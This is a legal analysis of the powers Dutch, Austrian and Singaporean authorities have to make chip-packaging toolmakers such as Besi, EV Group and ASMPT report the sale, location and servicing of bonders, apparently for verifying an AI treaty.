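A Dutch minister could probably add hybrid bonders to the export controls in a few months without a new act of parliament, as long as there were public-security reasons. The minister signed an amendment on 13 January 2025 that extended the controls to certain measuring and inspection equipment from 1 April, a date the Dutch government announced in *Klever* (2025). Officials would need to write the entry for bonders carefully if they wanted to cover service, because the current annex lists inspection machines but has no matching entries for the software and technology used with them. Listing Besi's machine alone might leave repair know-how uncontrolled.

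The Dutch tax and customs authority, the Belastingdienst, has a licence form that already covers software and technology related to advanced chip equipment. Companies can also use the form to submit a trial application before a formal one. If bonders were listed, the ministry could therefore learn of some planned sales before Besi signed the contracts.

### The Goods Availability Act and Nexperia

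The Goods Availability Act of 1952 gives the Dutch government a more drastic power over companies. A minister can issue orders to people with rights over goods if the minister considers this necessary to keep the goods available in preparation for an emergency. The government used this power against the chipmaker Nexperia in September 2025. According to Taylor Wessing (2025), no minister had used the Act before.

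Nexperia is a Chinese-owned company based in Nijmegen. On 30 September the Minister of Economic Affairs issued an order because of what he considered serious failures in its management. The ministry told members of parliament that it had concrete signs that the chief executive was moving production and money to a foreign party outside the Nexperia group. In a later letter, the ministry wrote that the minister feared the company would soon lose its European "front-end" production, the stage in which circuits are made on wafers, and the knowledge needed for it.

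Baker McKenzie's *Dutch government uses rare emergency powers to intervene in Chinese-owned Nexperia* (2025) also describes a risk that critical technology and production capacity would be unavailable in Europe during an emergency. The concern was future supply, because Nexperia was still producing chips when the minister intervened.

The order let the minister block or reverse company decisions that might harm Nexperia's interests, according to Taylor Wessing. The Dutch government's *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025) states that ordinary production could continue. The minister kept the order confidential at first because it concerned sensitive business matters. Third parties revealed it on 12 October, and he published a statement that day and informed parliament two days later, according to the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Brief van de Minister van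 Economische Zaken* (2025).

Separately from the government's order, the Enterprise Chamber of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal suspended the chief executive in company-law proceedings in October 2025. That ruling did not test how far the minister's powers under the Goods Availability Act extend. Members of the lower house of parliament asked whether the minister had known that enforcement was uncertain and might need a court's help (Tweede Kamer, 2025). Their question shows political doubt about the order but does not prove that it was unenforceable.

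On 19 November the minister suspended the order after talks with the Chinese authorities. The government welcomed China's steps to maintain the supply of chips and called the suspension constructive (*Update on invoking Goods Availability Act*, 2025). Treating the case as a settled precedent would require checking whether the order has since been reinstated and what the courts later decided.

The order was mainly about conduct, but the Act may also help officials obtain information. Article 7 allows the minister to appoint officials to supervise compliance with Articles 2 and 2a. The *Aanwijzingsbesluit toezichthoudende ambtenaren Wet beschikbaarheid goederen* (Staatscourant, 2025) appointed staff from the ministry's economic-security department from 1 August 2025, two months before the Nexperia order. These supervisors would probably have the general inspection powers already described,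 so they could ask Nexperia for board papers or transport records to check whether it was obeying an order.

This would not give them a general right to question Besi. Supervisors check compliance with duties under the Act, so without an order to Besi they may have nothing to check. The minister might try to include a reporting duty in an order, such as requiring Besi to give notice before moving a production line abroad. That would fit the Act's purpose, but it would be possible only if the Act's text allows an order to require reports as well as protect goods.

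An order to report bonders in foreign plants would fit the Act much less well. The Act covers people with rights over goods, and Besi normally gives up its rights over a machine when it sells it. The location of a bonder in Taiwan also has little to do with keeping goods available to the Netherlands in an emergency. The Act would be more useful if Besi were about to move its own bonder production out of Europe, but then the minister would ask about factories and stocks rather than customers.

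### The sample order for Besi

If Besi's Dutch company exported the four bonders in the sample case from the EU, and none of them is a listed item, Dutch officials could start with the records that Article 27 requires. The table compares those records with the three demands.

| Demand | What the required records should show | What they may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer and delivery site | Consignee's name and address; end user, where known | The plant's address, if the consignee is a contractor elsewhere |
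| Present location of each machine | Destination of a machine that Besi has serviced | The exact site, and any move after the last service |
| Service dates and work | The machine, the period of the work and the countries involved | Details of the repair; visits by a foreign subsidiary |

The first demand is therefore the easiest to enforce. Besi should have most of the information and must produce the required records on request. It could argue that an unlisted bonder is not a dual-use item, but the regulation's wording makes that a weak defence. Officials could check Besi's answer against customs declarations.

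For the second demand, officials would have to go beyond the required records and ask for Besi's installed-base record. As in Japan, they could justify this most easily if they suspected that the owner had moved the fourth bonder to a military plant. If they had no such suspicion, Besi could reasonably object that they were asking about a customer's property rather than checking compliance with export law.

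Like Japan's Article 55-8, the duty to keep records does not clearly require a company to trace a machine it has lost track of. But if Besi's Dutch engineers serviced the bonder after the move, their records should at least show the country where they worked.

Officials could get part of the answer to the third demand from technical assistance records. The law requires these records to state the period of the work, which may be less exact than the date of each visit, but not to include a full repair report. Dutch inspectors could ask for the original visit reports under their general powers, but they would have to explain why they needed them.

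As in Korea, listing hybrid bonders would help mainly with new exports. For bonders Besi had already exported without a licence, the ministry would still depend on older records, which Besi might lawfully discard after five years, before a treaty took effect.

It is also unclear whether the Netherlands could pass the answers to a treaty body. Article 23 lets member states exchange licensing and enforcement information with each other and the Commission, subject to confidentiality rules, so the Netherlands could compare records with Austria. Article 29 encourages dialogue with non-EU countries, which may include exchanging information, but it does not clearly permit a government to hand over a company's customer list. A treaty would therefore need a specific rule for sharing the records, regardless of whether the EU or its member states had the power to conclude it.

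## Austria: the Foreign Trade Act of 2011

Austria's economy minister has a clearer power than Dutch officials to question a toolmaker about unlisted machines. EV Group, the Austrian maker of wafer bonders, has the same record-keeping duties as Besi under the EU's dual-use regulation. Austria's Foreign Trade Act (Außenwirtschaftsgesetz) also lets the minister demand reports at any time. Under another clause, the minister must introduce a reporting duty, even for exports that need no licence, if certain of Austria's international obligations require it.

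On 26 November 2026, a parliamentary committee approved a bill to revise and rename the Act, according to OTS's *Wirtschaftsausschuss* (2026). The law firm CMS translates the new name as the Security Export Act in *New export controls* (2026). The governing coalition was aiming for a final vote on 9 December, according to news.at's *Gesetz für Rüstungsexporte im Ministerrat auf Weg gebracht*.

The wording of §§ 1 to 28 comes from Österreichisches Parlament's *Textgegenüberstellung*, an official comparison of the Act in force with a draft from early 2026. The final bill may differ from that draft. The later sections come from JUSLINE, a private legal database. Its copy of § 63, the main information power, dates from August 2020. The draft bill, Österreichisches Parlament's *Bundesgesetz, mit dem das Außenwirtschaftsgesetz 2011 geändert wird*, lists only one later amendment, a 2025 law on the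 federal ministries, so the copy is probably still accurate.

### Licences and existing reports

The minister for economy, energy and tourism licenses exports. Under § 14, defence goods and certain chemicals need an Austrian licence, while whether dual-use goods need a licence usually depends on the EU's control list. EV Group can therefore sell an unlisted bonder without a licence unless the minister intervenes.

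The minister can intervene in two ways. Under § 15, if he learns that a dual-use item may be meant for one of the uses in the EU's catch-all control, he must tell the exporter within three working days that it needs a licence. § 20 is broader and requires him to open a licensing procedure for any export that he has good reason to think may conflict with the Act's licensing criteria. These criteria include whether the recipient might endanger another country's security interests and the risk of diversion to a forbidden use.

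A bonder going to a secret chip plant might meet that test even if the plant had no link to nuclear weapons or an embargoed state. The draft would limit § 20 to public security and human rights. It would also let the minister order the exporter to supply specific information, and the export could not go ahead in the meantime.

Companies with a global licence, which covers many shipments to named recipients or countries, must already report their deliveries every year. The *First Foreign Trade Regulation 2011* (2011), available in the government's legal database RIS, is the ministerial regulation that fills in such details. Its table of contents on JUSLINE also lists a section on reports about exports and brokering of certain dual-use goods. An official would need to check whether those goods include any packaging tools.

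The bill would reduce some of this reporting. news.at reports that companies with regular exports could file one annual report instead of many individual ones. WKO's *Neues Sicherheitsexportgesetz* (2026), a summary by the Austrian chamber of commerce, mentions fewer reports for certain exports to low-risk countries. If the annual report gave only totals, a verifier could lose the date of each delivery.

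### The power to demand reports

Under § 63, the minister may demand reports and proof at any time and set a reasonable deadline, according to JUSLINE's *§ 63 AußWG 2011 Allgemeine Kontrollmaßnahmen*. The section does not limit this power to licence holders or companies that deal in listed items, but the minister may use it only to monitor compliance with the Act, with EU law on dual-use trade and sanctions, or with the international obligations named in § 4.

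This power probably covers bonders that are not on a control list. The Act regulates "transactions", which it defines to include any export of goods from Austria to a country outside the EU, deliveries to other member states and technical assistance. None of these definitions depends on whether an item is listed. The minister could ask EV Group about an ordinary sale to check whether the company kept the required records or whether the sale needed a licence.

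EV Group's best defence, like Besi's, would be that a worldwide count of bonders goes beyond the purpose of the power. A treaty covered by § 4 would weaken this defence, because monitoring compliance with its obligations is a permitted purpose. The company could still argue that monitoring compliance is different from collecting data for a treaty body.

Officials may enter the premises they are checking, question staff, copy documents and take photographs. They must normally give the owner or operator at least a week's notice, unless they have reason to think someone has broken the rules, in which case they must explain their suspicion. The owner or operator has to let them in, answer necessary questions and produce necessary documents.

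The Act sets the same five-year minimum for keeping records as the EU regulation, according to JUSLINE's *§ 65 AußWG 2011 Aufzeichnungs- und Aufbewahrungspflichten*. At least some of these records must give the end user's exact location, which is more useful to a verifier than the consignee's address in an EU export record. An official would have to check which transactions this requirement covers.

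The retention period may soon rise from five years to seven, which would preserve more evidence of past sales. news.at describes the bill as cutting the period from ten years to seven, but the ten years seem to come from the earlier draft. finanzen.at's *Neues Gesetz für Rüstungsexporte in der Warteschleife* (2026) reported that the chamber of commerce objected in October to that draft's increase from five years to ten.

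The Act lists criminal offences in §§ 79 to 84 and administrative offences in §§ 85 to 87. The penalty amounts, and the penalty for ignoring a demand under § 63, are unconfirmed. The bill would make pure reporting failures administrative offences, so a company that exported lawfully but forgot a required report would no longer face a criminal court. That is reasonable for paperwork errors, but it could leave a treaty reporting duty with a weak penalty.

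### Austrian engineers abroad

The Act's definition of technical assistance covers work outside the EU by companies based in Austria, Austrian residents, and Austrian citizens wherever they live. This is wider than the EU regulation's definition, which depends on residence or place of business. An Austrian engineer at EV Group's subsidiary in Asia could fall under the Act's definition.

A visit covered by the definition does not necessarily need a licence. Sections 22 and 23 restrict assistance connected with weapons of mass destruction or other weapons, so an engineer recalibrating a bonder at a commercial memory plant would normally need no permission. The definition matters more for § 63, under which the minister could ask when EV Group's engineers visited a suspicious plant and what they did there, to check whether the work had a forbidden military purpose.

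The draft would go further by letting the minister create reporting duties for technical assistance with dual-use goods, even if the assistance needed no licence. He could do so only where directly applicable EU law authorised it and he needed the reports to examine the goods' end use.

### Reporting duties to carry out a treaty

Under § 19(2), the minister must impose a reporting duty by regulation if international obligations within the meaning of § 4 require one. The duty can cover imports, exports, transit and brokering between non-EU countries, even if the transactions need no licence. If an AI treaty qualified under § 4, Austria could make EV Group report future bonder exports without a new act of parliament.

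The minister's regulation must specify, among other things, the goods, the destination countries, the end user and the end use. It may also require documents that prove the end use. The company would then proceed as follows:

1. It reports the planned export to the ministry.
2. It waits for written confirmation, which the minister must send within three working days.
3. If the minister warns that a licence may be necessary, it waits up to two more weeks from the date of the report for his decision.

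Whether an AI treaty would qualify depends on § 4, whose title refers to compliance with international obligations. If § 4 covers Austria's treaty obligations in general, the minister could act once the treaty bound Austria. If it names particular treaties, parliament would have to add the new one. In either case, the treaty would have to require the reports.

The clause also appears largely untested. The preamble to the November 2023 version of the First Foreign Trade Regulation cites § 19(3), which allows reporting duties that EU law authorises, but not § 19(2). The minister might also need someone else's agreement, because § 77 sets special rules for making regulations. The minister needed another body's agreement for parts of RIS's *Second Foreign Trade Regulation 2019* (2015), which rests partly on the Act's sanctions clause.

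Other provisions of the Act could supplement a reporting regulation, but each has limits.

| Provision | When the minister can use it | Machines already sold | Service visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| § 63, demand for reports | To monitor the Act, EU export law or obligations under § 4 | Yes, if the company still has the information | Yes |
| § 19(2), reporting regulation | When an obligation under § 4 requires it | No | Only exports of parts, software or technology |
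| § 14(3), licensing regulation | When necessary for an obligation under § 4 or Austria's security, if EU law allows | No | Only exports of parts, software or technology |
| §§ 19(1) and 25, sanctions | When a sanctions measure of the EU, the OSCE or the UN Security Council requires reports | No | Yes |

The sanctions route covers service visits because it applies to all transactions the Act defines, including technical assistance. It would suit an embargo on one country's chip plants, but not a register of bonders in every country, because such a register is not really a sanction.

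A reporting regulation under § 19(2) would not cover bonders that EV Group delivered within the EU, because the clause applies only to trade with non-EU countries. It also would not cover a customer's decision to move a machine. But the regulation could require a report if EV Group bought back a used bonder in one non-EU country and sold it to a plant in another, because the Act treats that sale as brokering.

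The company might challenge such a regulation under EU law. It has to delay each shipment until the ministry confirms the report, and it could argue that this delay is an export restriction that only the EU may impose. The risk is greater for a licensing regulation, which § 14(3) expressly allows only if EU law does not prevent it.

Austria has written dedicated reporting rules for earlier treaties. The Foreign Trade Act has a chapter on chemical and biological weapons, and a separate law covers nuclear safeguards. Parliament might therefore prefer a specific statute for AI, which could also cover past sales and service visits.

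It is also unclear whether the ministry could send the answers to a treaty body. The data-exchange provision in JUSLINE's *§ 70 AußWG 2011 Internationaler Datenverkehr* covers licensing decisions and certain suspected transactions. EV Group's list of unlisted machines at ordinary plants would not fall into either category. An official would need to check which foreign recipients § 70 allows, but the treaty or its implementing act would probably have to permit sending the full list.

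### Investment control and crisis laws

Austria's investment control law gives officials no useful information about an exporter's machines. UNCTAD's English version of the *Federal Act on the Control of Foreign Direct Investments* (2020) concerns permission for foreign investments. If a foreign company wanted to buy EV Group, officials could examine the buyer, but they would have no reason to ask where EV Group's customers keep their bonders. Even information about buyers can be incomplete. OTS reported that the opposition Greens complained in committee that the ministry still did not know who ultimately owned the largest stake in Vienna Airport.

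The EU Chips Act applies in Austria as it does in the Netherlands, with the same focus on supply risks. Austria may also have a crisis-supply law with a broader power to require information, but this is unconfirmed. Such a law would probably be no more suitable for questions about foreign plants than the Dutch Goods Availability Act.

### The sample order for EV Group

If EV Group shipped the four bonders in the sample case from Austria and none of them was a listed item, the minister could base the whole order on § 63.

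EV Group would have few grounds to withhold the buyer's name and the delivery site, since it already has to keep export records. The ministry could compare the company's answer with customs declarations, though whether it has access to them needs checking. § 20 lets other ministers give the economy minister details of goods, routes and the people involved when he is examining a suspicious export. He may use this information only to enforce the Act and EU law, so it is doubtful that he could use it for a general treaty inventory.

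The minister could demand the installed-base record to find out where the machines are now. EV Group might answer that it had lost track of the fourth bonder. § 63 lets officials require a company to carry out "certain work operations" if the effort and cost are proportionate. The phrase appears beside powers to take samples and photographs, so it more likely refers to demonstrations during an inspection, but the minister could argue that it includes searching service files or calling the customer.

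The minister could also demand the dates of service visits and a description of the work, at least for engineers the Austrian company employs. Their reports might show that the fourth bonder had moved. As with Besi, the minister might not be able to obtain reports held only by a foreign subsidiary.

The ministry would find EV Group's answers harder to check than Besi's. Besi is listed on a stock exchange and publishes order totals for its investors. These totals don't include addresses, so they would not reveal a hidden plant, but an official could use them to notice that a reported total was too low. EV Group is privately held and has no stock-market investors to update. An Austrian limited company normally has to file annual accounts, but these give financial totals and do not list machines by customer. The official would therefore have to rely on customs data, information from customers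 and an inspection of EV Group's books.

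## Singapore: the Strategic Goods (Control) Act and ASMPT

Under Singapore's general law on imports and exports, the customs chief can probably order ASMPT to answer questions about unlisted bonders that left from Singapore. A minister could also use that law to require regular reports on unlisted bonders, without a treaty or a new Act. The Strategic Goods (Control) Act, which contains the licensing system, is much narrower because it mostly concerns listed items and weapons of mass destruction. Neither law covers a bonder that ASMPT builds in another country and ships directly from there.

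The text of the Strategic Goods (Control) Act used here comes from an unofficial archive copy of Singapore Statutes Online's *Strategic Goods (Control) Act 2002* (2002). The copy includes a change that took effect in July 2025. The text of the other two Acts discussed in detail comes from the same archive. Anyone drafting an order would need to check all three Acts on the official site for later amendments.

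### Permits for goods, technology and brokering

Section 5 of the Act forbids anyone to take "strategic goods", Singapore's term for listed items, out of the country without a permit from the Director-General of Customs. The current list took effect on 1 December 2025, according to Singapore Customs' *Strategic Goods Control Overview*, and draws on the EU's dual-use list. The minister could add bonders to the list by an order in the government gazette, if they can be used for both military and non-military purposes.

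The rules cover more than ordinary exports:

- A company needs a permit to move a listed machine from one ship or aircraft to another in Singapore, or to bring one through on the way to another country.
- It also needs one to send listed technology abroad from Singapore electronically, or to put the technology on a computer in Singapore that people abroad can access.
- A broker who arranges a sale that moves goods between two foreign countries must register if the minister has named those goods in a separate order.

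Singapore's catch-all control covers unlisted goods only if they are intended or likely to be used for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or for missiles that can deliver them. It applies when an officer has notified the exporter of such a use, or when the exporter knows or reasonably suspects it. The Act has no equivalent of the Japanese and European rules on conventional military uses. Under this Act, ASMPT could therefore ship an unlisted bonder without a permit to a plant that makes processors for ordinary military drones.

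Even if Singapore listed bonders, service visits would create few permit records, because the Act exempts technology necessary to install, operate, maintain or repair a lawfully exported machine. ASMPT could send repair instructions for such a bonder without a permit, whereas ASML may need a Dutch licence to do the same for its scanners. The exemption doesn't mention upgrades, so listed software that made a bonder more accurate might still need a permit. The exemption may also not cover machines that never passed through Singapore, because the Act defines exporting as taking goods out of Singapore.

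An engineer who flies to a foreign plant and explains a repair in person is not sending technology electronically from Singapore. The visit needs no permit unless the engineer carries a listed part, or a document or device containing listed technology that the exemption does not cover.

The Director-General could try to get more information through permit conditions, such as a duty to report when a listed bonder moves. Under section 9, breaking a condition is a crime only if the minister's regulations prescribe that condition. If the Director-General wrote the duty into a single permit, ASMPT would mainly risk losing that permit, which matters little once the machine has shipped. The minister would do better to put the condition in the regulations.

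### What triggers the Act's information powers

Under section 10, permit holders and registered brokers must keep the records and submit the reports that regulations require on their permitted transactions. The workload depends on the type of permit. Singapore Statutes Online's *Strategic Goods (Control) Regulations* (2004) distinguish a single-use permit, which covers one shipment, from a bulk permit, which covers many over a stated period. Since August 2020, bulk permit holders have had to report monthly and keep more kinds of documents, according to the legal news site Global Compliance News. If Singapore listed bonders and ASMPT held a bulk permit, customs would receive monthly reports on its shipments. What the reports must contain and how long records must be kept would need checking in the current regulations.

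Under section 11, a senior customs officer can send a written notice to anyone the officer considers able to give information "relating to any act referred to in section 5, 6 or 9", which cover transfers, brokering and broken permit conditions. This power does not depend on a permit or a suspected offence. The officer can use the notice to demand information, particular documents or all documents of a certain kind. The recipient could be ASMPT, its freight company or a former employee.

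It is debatable whether exporting an unlisted bonder is such an act. The customs service could argue that it is, because section 5(2) first refers to exporting "any goods" and only then sets out the link to weapons that makes a permit necessary. Another subsection describes sending technology abroad as an "act referred to" in section 5(2) without mentioning weapons. If the link to weapons is not part of the "act", officers can ask about any export.

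ASMPT would answer that Parliament passed the Act to control strategic goods and weapons of mass destruction, so section 5 does not apply to exports that involve neither. This is the more natural reading, especially since Singapore has another law for ordinary goods. An officer could still use section 11 to find out whether a suspicious sale fell under the catch-all control.

Officers need stronger grounds to enter and search premises. A magistrate can issue a warrant, valid for one month, if sworn information gives reasonable cause to believe that the premises contain evidence of an offence. A senior officer may search without a warrant if someone is likely to remove evidence of an illegal transfer or brokering deal before a magistrate can act. During a search, officers may inspect computers and require staff to help them, which could give them access to an installed-base record.

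Singapore Customs also reviews documents and audits past shipments. But the Act, unlike Austria's § 63, gives customs officers no general right to enter a toolmaker's office for a routine check.

### The general import and export law

The Regulation of Imports and Exports Act applies to almost all movable goods, whether or not Singapore lists them. Under section 30 of Singapore Statutes Online's *Regulation of Imports and Exports Act 1995* (1995), the Director-General may demand any document or information that he or she considers necessary to carry out powers and duties under the Act. He or she may demand it from anyone on whose behalf goods "have been" exported, and from anyone "concerned or interested" in the goods or their export.

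The Director-General can therefore ask questions for the general administration of the Act, without a permit file or suspicion, and can ask about past exports. The section sets no time limit for such questions, although an old export is hard to trace if the company has discarded its records.

ASMPT could object that the Director-General's duties concern goods crossing Singapore's border, and that a bonder now in Taiwan crossed it three years ago. The Director-General could reply that the machine's current location helps show whether the exporter declared the true destination. That argument is good for a recent shipment or a suspicious buyer, but poor for an old machine at a well-known memory plant.

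Still, ASMPT would probably find it harder to resist a demand for information than Disco would in Japan. The Singapore test is what the Director-General "considers necessary", whereas METI has to show that it needs the information. A Singapore court could set aside a demand made for an unrelated purpose, but it would probably give the Director-General more freedom to decide which facts are useful.

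Section 30 also covers imports, so Singapore could use it to track foreign-made machines arriving at its plants. For example, the Director-General could ask Micron about bonders imported from Korea or the Netherlands for its planned HBM or packaging work in Singapore. The section would not cover a bonder that ASMPT builds in Singapore and sells to a plant there, because the machine never crosses the border.

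### Regular reports on unlisted tools

Singapore could use regulations to require routine reporting on unlisted bonders. Section 3 lets the minister require importers, exporters, carriers and other specified parties to give the Director-General particulars "relating to" goods that enter or leave Singapore. The minister can choose the class of goods, the form of the report and the deadline. The regulations go to Parliament after publication, but the Act doesn't require a vote beforehand.

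Singapore's minister doesn't need a treaty, unlike Austria's minister under § 19(2). The regulations would still have to serve the Act's purpose of registering, regulating and controlling trade, and a count of sensitive chipmaking machines seems to fit that purpose.

A regulation could clearly require ASMPT to report the serial number, buyer and delivery site of each bonder it exports. It is less clear whether the minister could also make ASMPT report every later move of a bonder. The bonder's new location is information relating to exported goods, but ASMPT could argue that section 3 covers trade across Singapore's border, not what a foreign owner does with its property.

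Service visits fit even less well because a visit is not a movement of goods. The minister could get some of the same information by requiring exporters of spare parts to state which bonder each part is for and where that bonder is. Each shipment would then update the register, at least for machines that ASMPT supplies from Singapore.

### The customs and statistics laws

The table of contents of the *Customs Act 1960* (1960), as in force from 21 November 2022, lists several provisions that could help. Section 87 concerns the preservation of records, section 88 gives the Director-General a further power to obtain information, section 90 concerns the retention of trade documents, and section 91 concerns people who must give information or produce documents. An official would need to check whether these sections cover all goods or only those relevant to customs duties. If section 90 covers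 all goods, it may preserve documents that the Director-General could later demand under section 30.

The Statistics Act might let officials survey ASMPT's production and exports. Statistics laws commonly bar officials from using a company's answers for anything but statistics, so a survey might give a verifier national totals but no addresses. Whether Singapore's law has this restriction is unconfirmed.

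### The Significant Investments Review Act

Singapore's *Significant Investments Review Act 2024* (Singapore Statutes Online, 2024) is meant to control who owns companies that are critical to the country's national security. Section 17 lets the minister designate a company that was formed in Singapore, carries out any activity there or supplies anyone there, so it doesn't matter where ASMPT's parent is incorporated.

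The government published its first list of designated companies on 31 May 2024, according to Morgan Lewis' *Significant Investments Review Act Update* (2024). None of the nine companies on the list makes packaging tools. AJOT's *Singapore designates ST Logistics, Shell among critical entities* names the local units of Shell and ExxonMobil, the Singapore Refining Company, ST Logistics, Sembcorp Specialised Construction and four ST Engineering companies. It is unconfirmed whether the minister has designated a toolmaker since then.

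If the minister designated ASMPT, section 30 of this Act would let the minister order the company to take any action in relation to its business that the minister considers necessary. The grounds are national security and the security and reliability of the company's activities. The wording seems broad enough to cover an order to report, and the minister would not have to show that the machines had left from Singapore.

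However, designation would be an extreme way to obtain a list of bonders. Investors would by default need approval before their holdings reached 12, 25 or 50 per cent, and the minister could direct the company to remove its chief executive on national security grounds. A buyer or a bank might worry more about those powers than about the reports.

Section 35 of the Act also lets the authorities require any person, designated or not, to provide documents and information they reasonably need for their functions under the Act. To decide whether to designate ASMPT, they could ask what it produces in Singapore and who its main customers are. They could hardly justify asking for the serial number of every bonder in Taiwan, because the answer would reveal little about whether Singapore needs to control the company's ownership.

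### Penalties

Singapore's fines for refusing to answer are small, as in Korea and Japan, but a reporting regulation could carry a much larger fine. The amounts below are in Singapore dollars. A court can impose both a fine and a prison term.

| Offence | Maximum fine | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|
| Exporting a listed item without a permit, first offence | $100,000 or three times the value of the goods, whichever is greater | Two years |
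| Breaking a permit condition that the regulations prescribe | $50,000 | One year |
| Refusing to answer a section 11 notice | $10,000 | Six months |
| Giving a false answer to a section 11 notice | $50,000 | One year |
| Refusing a demand under the import and export law | $6,000 | Six months |
| Giving false information under the import and export law | $10,000 | Two years |
| Breaking a reporting regulation under the import and export law, first offence | $100,000 or three times the value of the goods, whichever is greater | Two years |

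The penalties listed for a reporting regulation are maximums, and the minister could set lower ones. At the maximum, a company that concealed a shipment could be fined three times the bonder's price. The prison term for simply refusing to answer matters more than the $6,000 fine. Under both laws, a court can convict a director or manager who agreed to the company's offence or whose own failings caused it.

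### Passing the answers abroad

The Strategic Goods (Control) Act protects the information that officers collect under it. Without consent, officers can give it to a foreign authority only to investigate or prosecute an offence, and only under further conditions. These limits would rule out sending a treaty body a routine list of bonders.

The import and export law is more flexible. Section 31 of the version published by Singapore Statutes Online allows disclosure to comply with a "prescribed agreement" between Singapore and a foreign country. The foreign country must normally promise to keep the information confidential, and disclosure must not be likely to harm Singapore's essential security interests. The government could therefore try to prescribe an AI treaty as one of these agreements and answer requests from the treaty's other members.

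Section 31 would be difficult to use if the reports go to an international organisation. It refers to information requested by a "foreign country", defined as a country or territory outside Singapore, and a treaty body is neither. Member states might have to request the information themselves and pass it on, or Singapore might have to amend the section.

Publishing national totals might not solve the problem. With the minister's approval, a public agency can publish compiled trade information if nobody could reasonably use it to identify the company concerned. If ASMPT were the only large exporter of TC bonders in Singapore, readers could identify it even from an annual total.

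### Which ASMPT company an order could bind

ASMPT is a group of companies, so an order has to name one of them. The parent, ASMPT Limited, has long been incorporated in the Cayman Islands, listed in Hong Kong and headquartered in Singapore. An official would need the latest annual report to confirm these details and find out which factories build the bonders.

A Singapore operating company that exports bonders is the easiest member of the group to bind, because it is the exporter under both trade laws and officers can deliver a demand to its registered office.

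These powers probably cover the parent as well. The import and export law allows officers to serve a company at its "principal place of business", so they could deliver a demand to a Singapore headquarters even though the parent is incorporated elsewhere. They would also have to show that the parent was concerned or interested in the goods. This should be easy if the parent negotiated the sale or keeps the group's service records, but harder if it only owns shares in the exporter. The Hong Kong listing does not affect these powers.

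If a factory outside Singapore ships a bonder directly to a foreign customer, section 30 of the import and export law does not apply, because nothing leaves Singapore. The section does apply if the factory sends the machine through Singapore and a carrier moves it to another ship there. The Singapore headquarters might have brokered the direct sale, but the Strategic Goods (Control) Act covers brokering only for goods that the minister has specified or that have a link to weapons of mass destruction.

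### The sample order for ASMPT

If ASMPT's Singapore operating company exported the four bonders from Singapore and none of them is a listed item, the Director-General could base the whole order on section 30 of the import and export law and set the 30-day deadline.

ASMPT would have little reason to withhold the buyer's name and the delivery site, because the customs service probably has electronic declarations for the shipments and could compare them with the company's answer. The company could not safely refuse to answer on the ground that a true answer might reveal an offence, because prosecutors may use answers given under section 30 even if they incriminate the company.

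To learn where the machines are now, the Director-General would have to ask for the installed-base record. ASMPT might argue that this request goes beyond the administration of trade. That argument would be stronger for the three bonders that never moved than for the fourth, because the fourth bonder's new site may cast doubt on the original declaration. If ASMPT had lost track of the fourth bonder, it would probably have a "lawful excuse" for not giving its address, because section 30, like Japan's Article 55-8, does not clearly oblige a company to investigate.

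A demand for the dates of service visits would be the hardest to justify. The Director-General could ask for them as information about exported goods, and could more easily ask about parts that engineers carried from Singapore. A visit by staff of a foreign subsidiary, using parts already in that country, would have almost no connection with Singapore's trade.

If ASMPT had built and shipped the four bonders in another country, the Director-General could not use section 30 to make any of the three demands. A section 11 notice would still be possible if an officer suspected a link to weapons of mass destruction. Otherwise, a verifier would do better to ask the government of the country where the factory is.

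If Besi's Singapore subsidiary exported the four bonders from Singapore, the Director-General could question it in the same way under section 30 of the import and export law. Dutch officials could question the parent about the same machines if it had arranged the sale from the Netherlands, so Besi could receive orders from both governments.

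## Whether an order reaches machines and service records abroad

An order to a toolmaker is harder to enforce when the machine is in another country, where a local subsidiary employs the engineers and keeps the service log. If its statute is broad enough, the toolmaker's home government can often order the parent company to hand over records that the parent can obtain from abroad. But the government cannot enforce an order in the subsidiary's country, and if the log is in China, sending it to the parent may break Chinese law.

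### Where the engineers and their records are

Much of a toolmaker's work happens outside its home state. According to Besi's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the company is based in Duiven and has eight development and production facilities in Asia and Europe, and 13 sales and service offices across Europe, Asia and North America. About 66 per cent of its staff work in Asia, though that figure includes factory workers as well as service engineers. Asia provided 67 to 78 per cent of revenue each year from 2021 to 2025, so most of the machines Besi sold in those years are probably there.

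Besi's map of its operations shows five Chinese cities, Taiwan, Korea, Singapore, Malaysia and several other places in Asia, as well as a site in Radfeld, Austria. Some of these sites are in states that have their own powers to demand information. Austria's economy minister, for example, could question a Besi company in Radfeld under § 63, just as he could question EV Group.

The service records may be easier to reach than the engineers. Besi's audit committee oversees work on a "global ERP system", software for managing orders, stock and accounts. If engineers in Taiwan enter their visit reports there, staff in Duiven may be able to read them without asking the subsidiary. It is unconfirmed whether the engineers do this, or where the other five toolmakers' service units are located. An official would need each group's list of subsidiaries before deciding which company to name in an order.

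### What a state may order and where it may enforce

Under international law, a state may regulate what its own companies and citizens do abroad, but it needs the consent of the local authorities to enforce those rules there. The Netherlands may therefore require a Dutch company to report on work in Taiwan, but Dutch officials may not search an office or seize a server there unless the authorities in Taiwan agree. Otherwise, they have to enforce the rule at home, for example by fining the company or inspecting its Dutch premises.

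A company normally has the nationality of the country under whose law it is incorporated, so a subsidiary incorporated in Taiwan is a Taiwanese company even if Besi owns all its shares. If a Dutch official wrote to the subsidiary directly, it could ignore the letter without much risk, unless it had assets or staff in the Netherlands.

The official would do better to order the Dutch parent to produce documents it controls. A parent that owns all the shares can normally choose the subsidiary's directors and have them send the log. Its control is weaker in a joint venture, and it may have none over an independent dealer that services machines under contract.

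The statute must also authorise the order. Courts often presume that statutory powers stop at the border unless the wording shows otherwise. Skadden's *EU Court Upholds Commission's Power To Demand Data Held by Foreign Companies* (2024) mentions British rulings that limited regulators' reach abroad in fraud and antitrust cases. Japan's Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act is clearer than most on this point, because it covers work that a Japanese company's employees and agents do abroad. It doesn't clearly cover a separate foreign company that the Japanese company owns.

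### The Nuctech case

A dispute between the European Commission and Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, is the leading recent test of demands for records abroad. In April 2024 the Commission inspected Nuctech's Polish and Dutch subsidiaries because it suspected that foreign subsidies were distorting competition in the EU, and it asked for employees' mailboxes. The subsidiaries said the emails were on their parent company's servers in China. They asked the EU's General Court to annul the inspection decision and to suspend it in the meantime.

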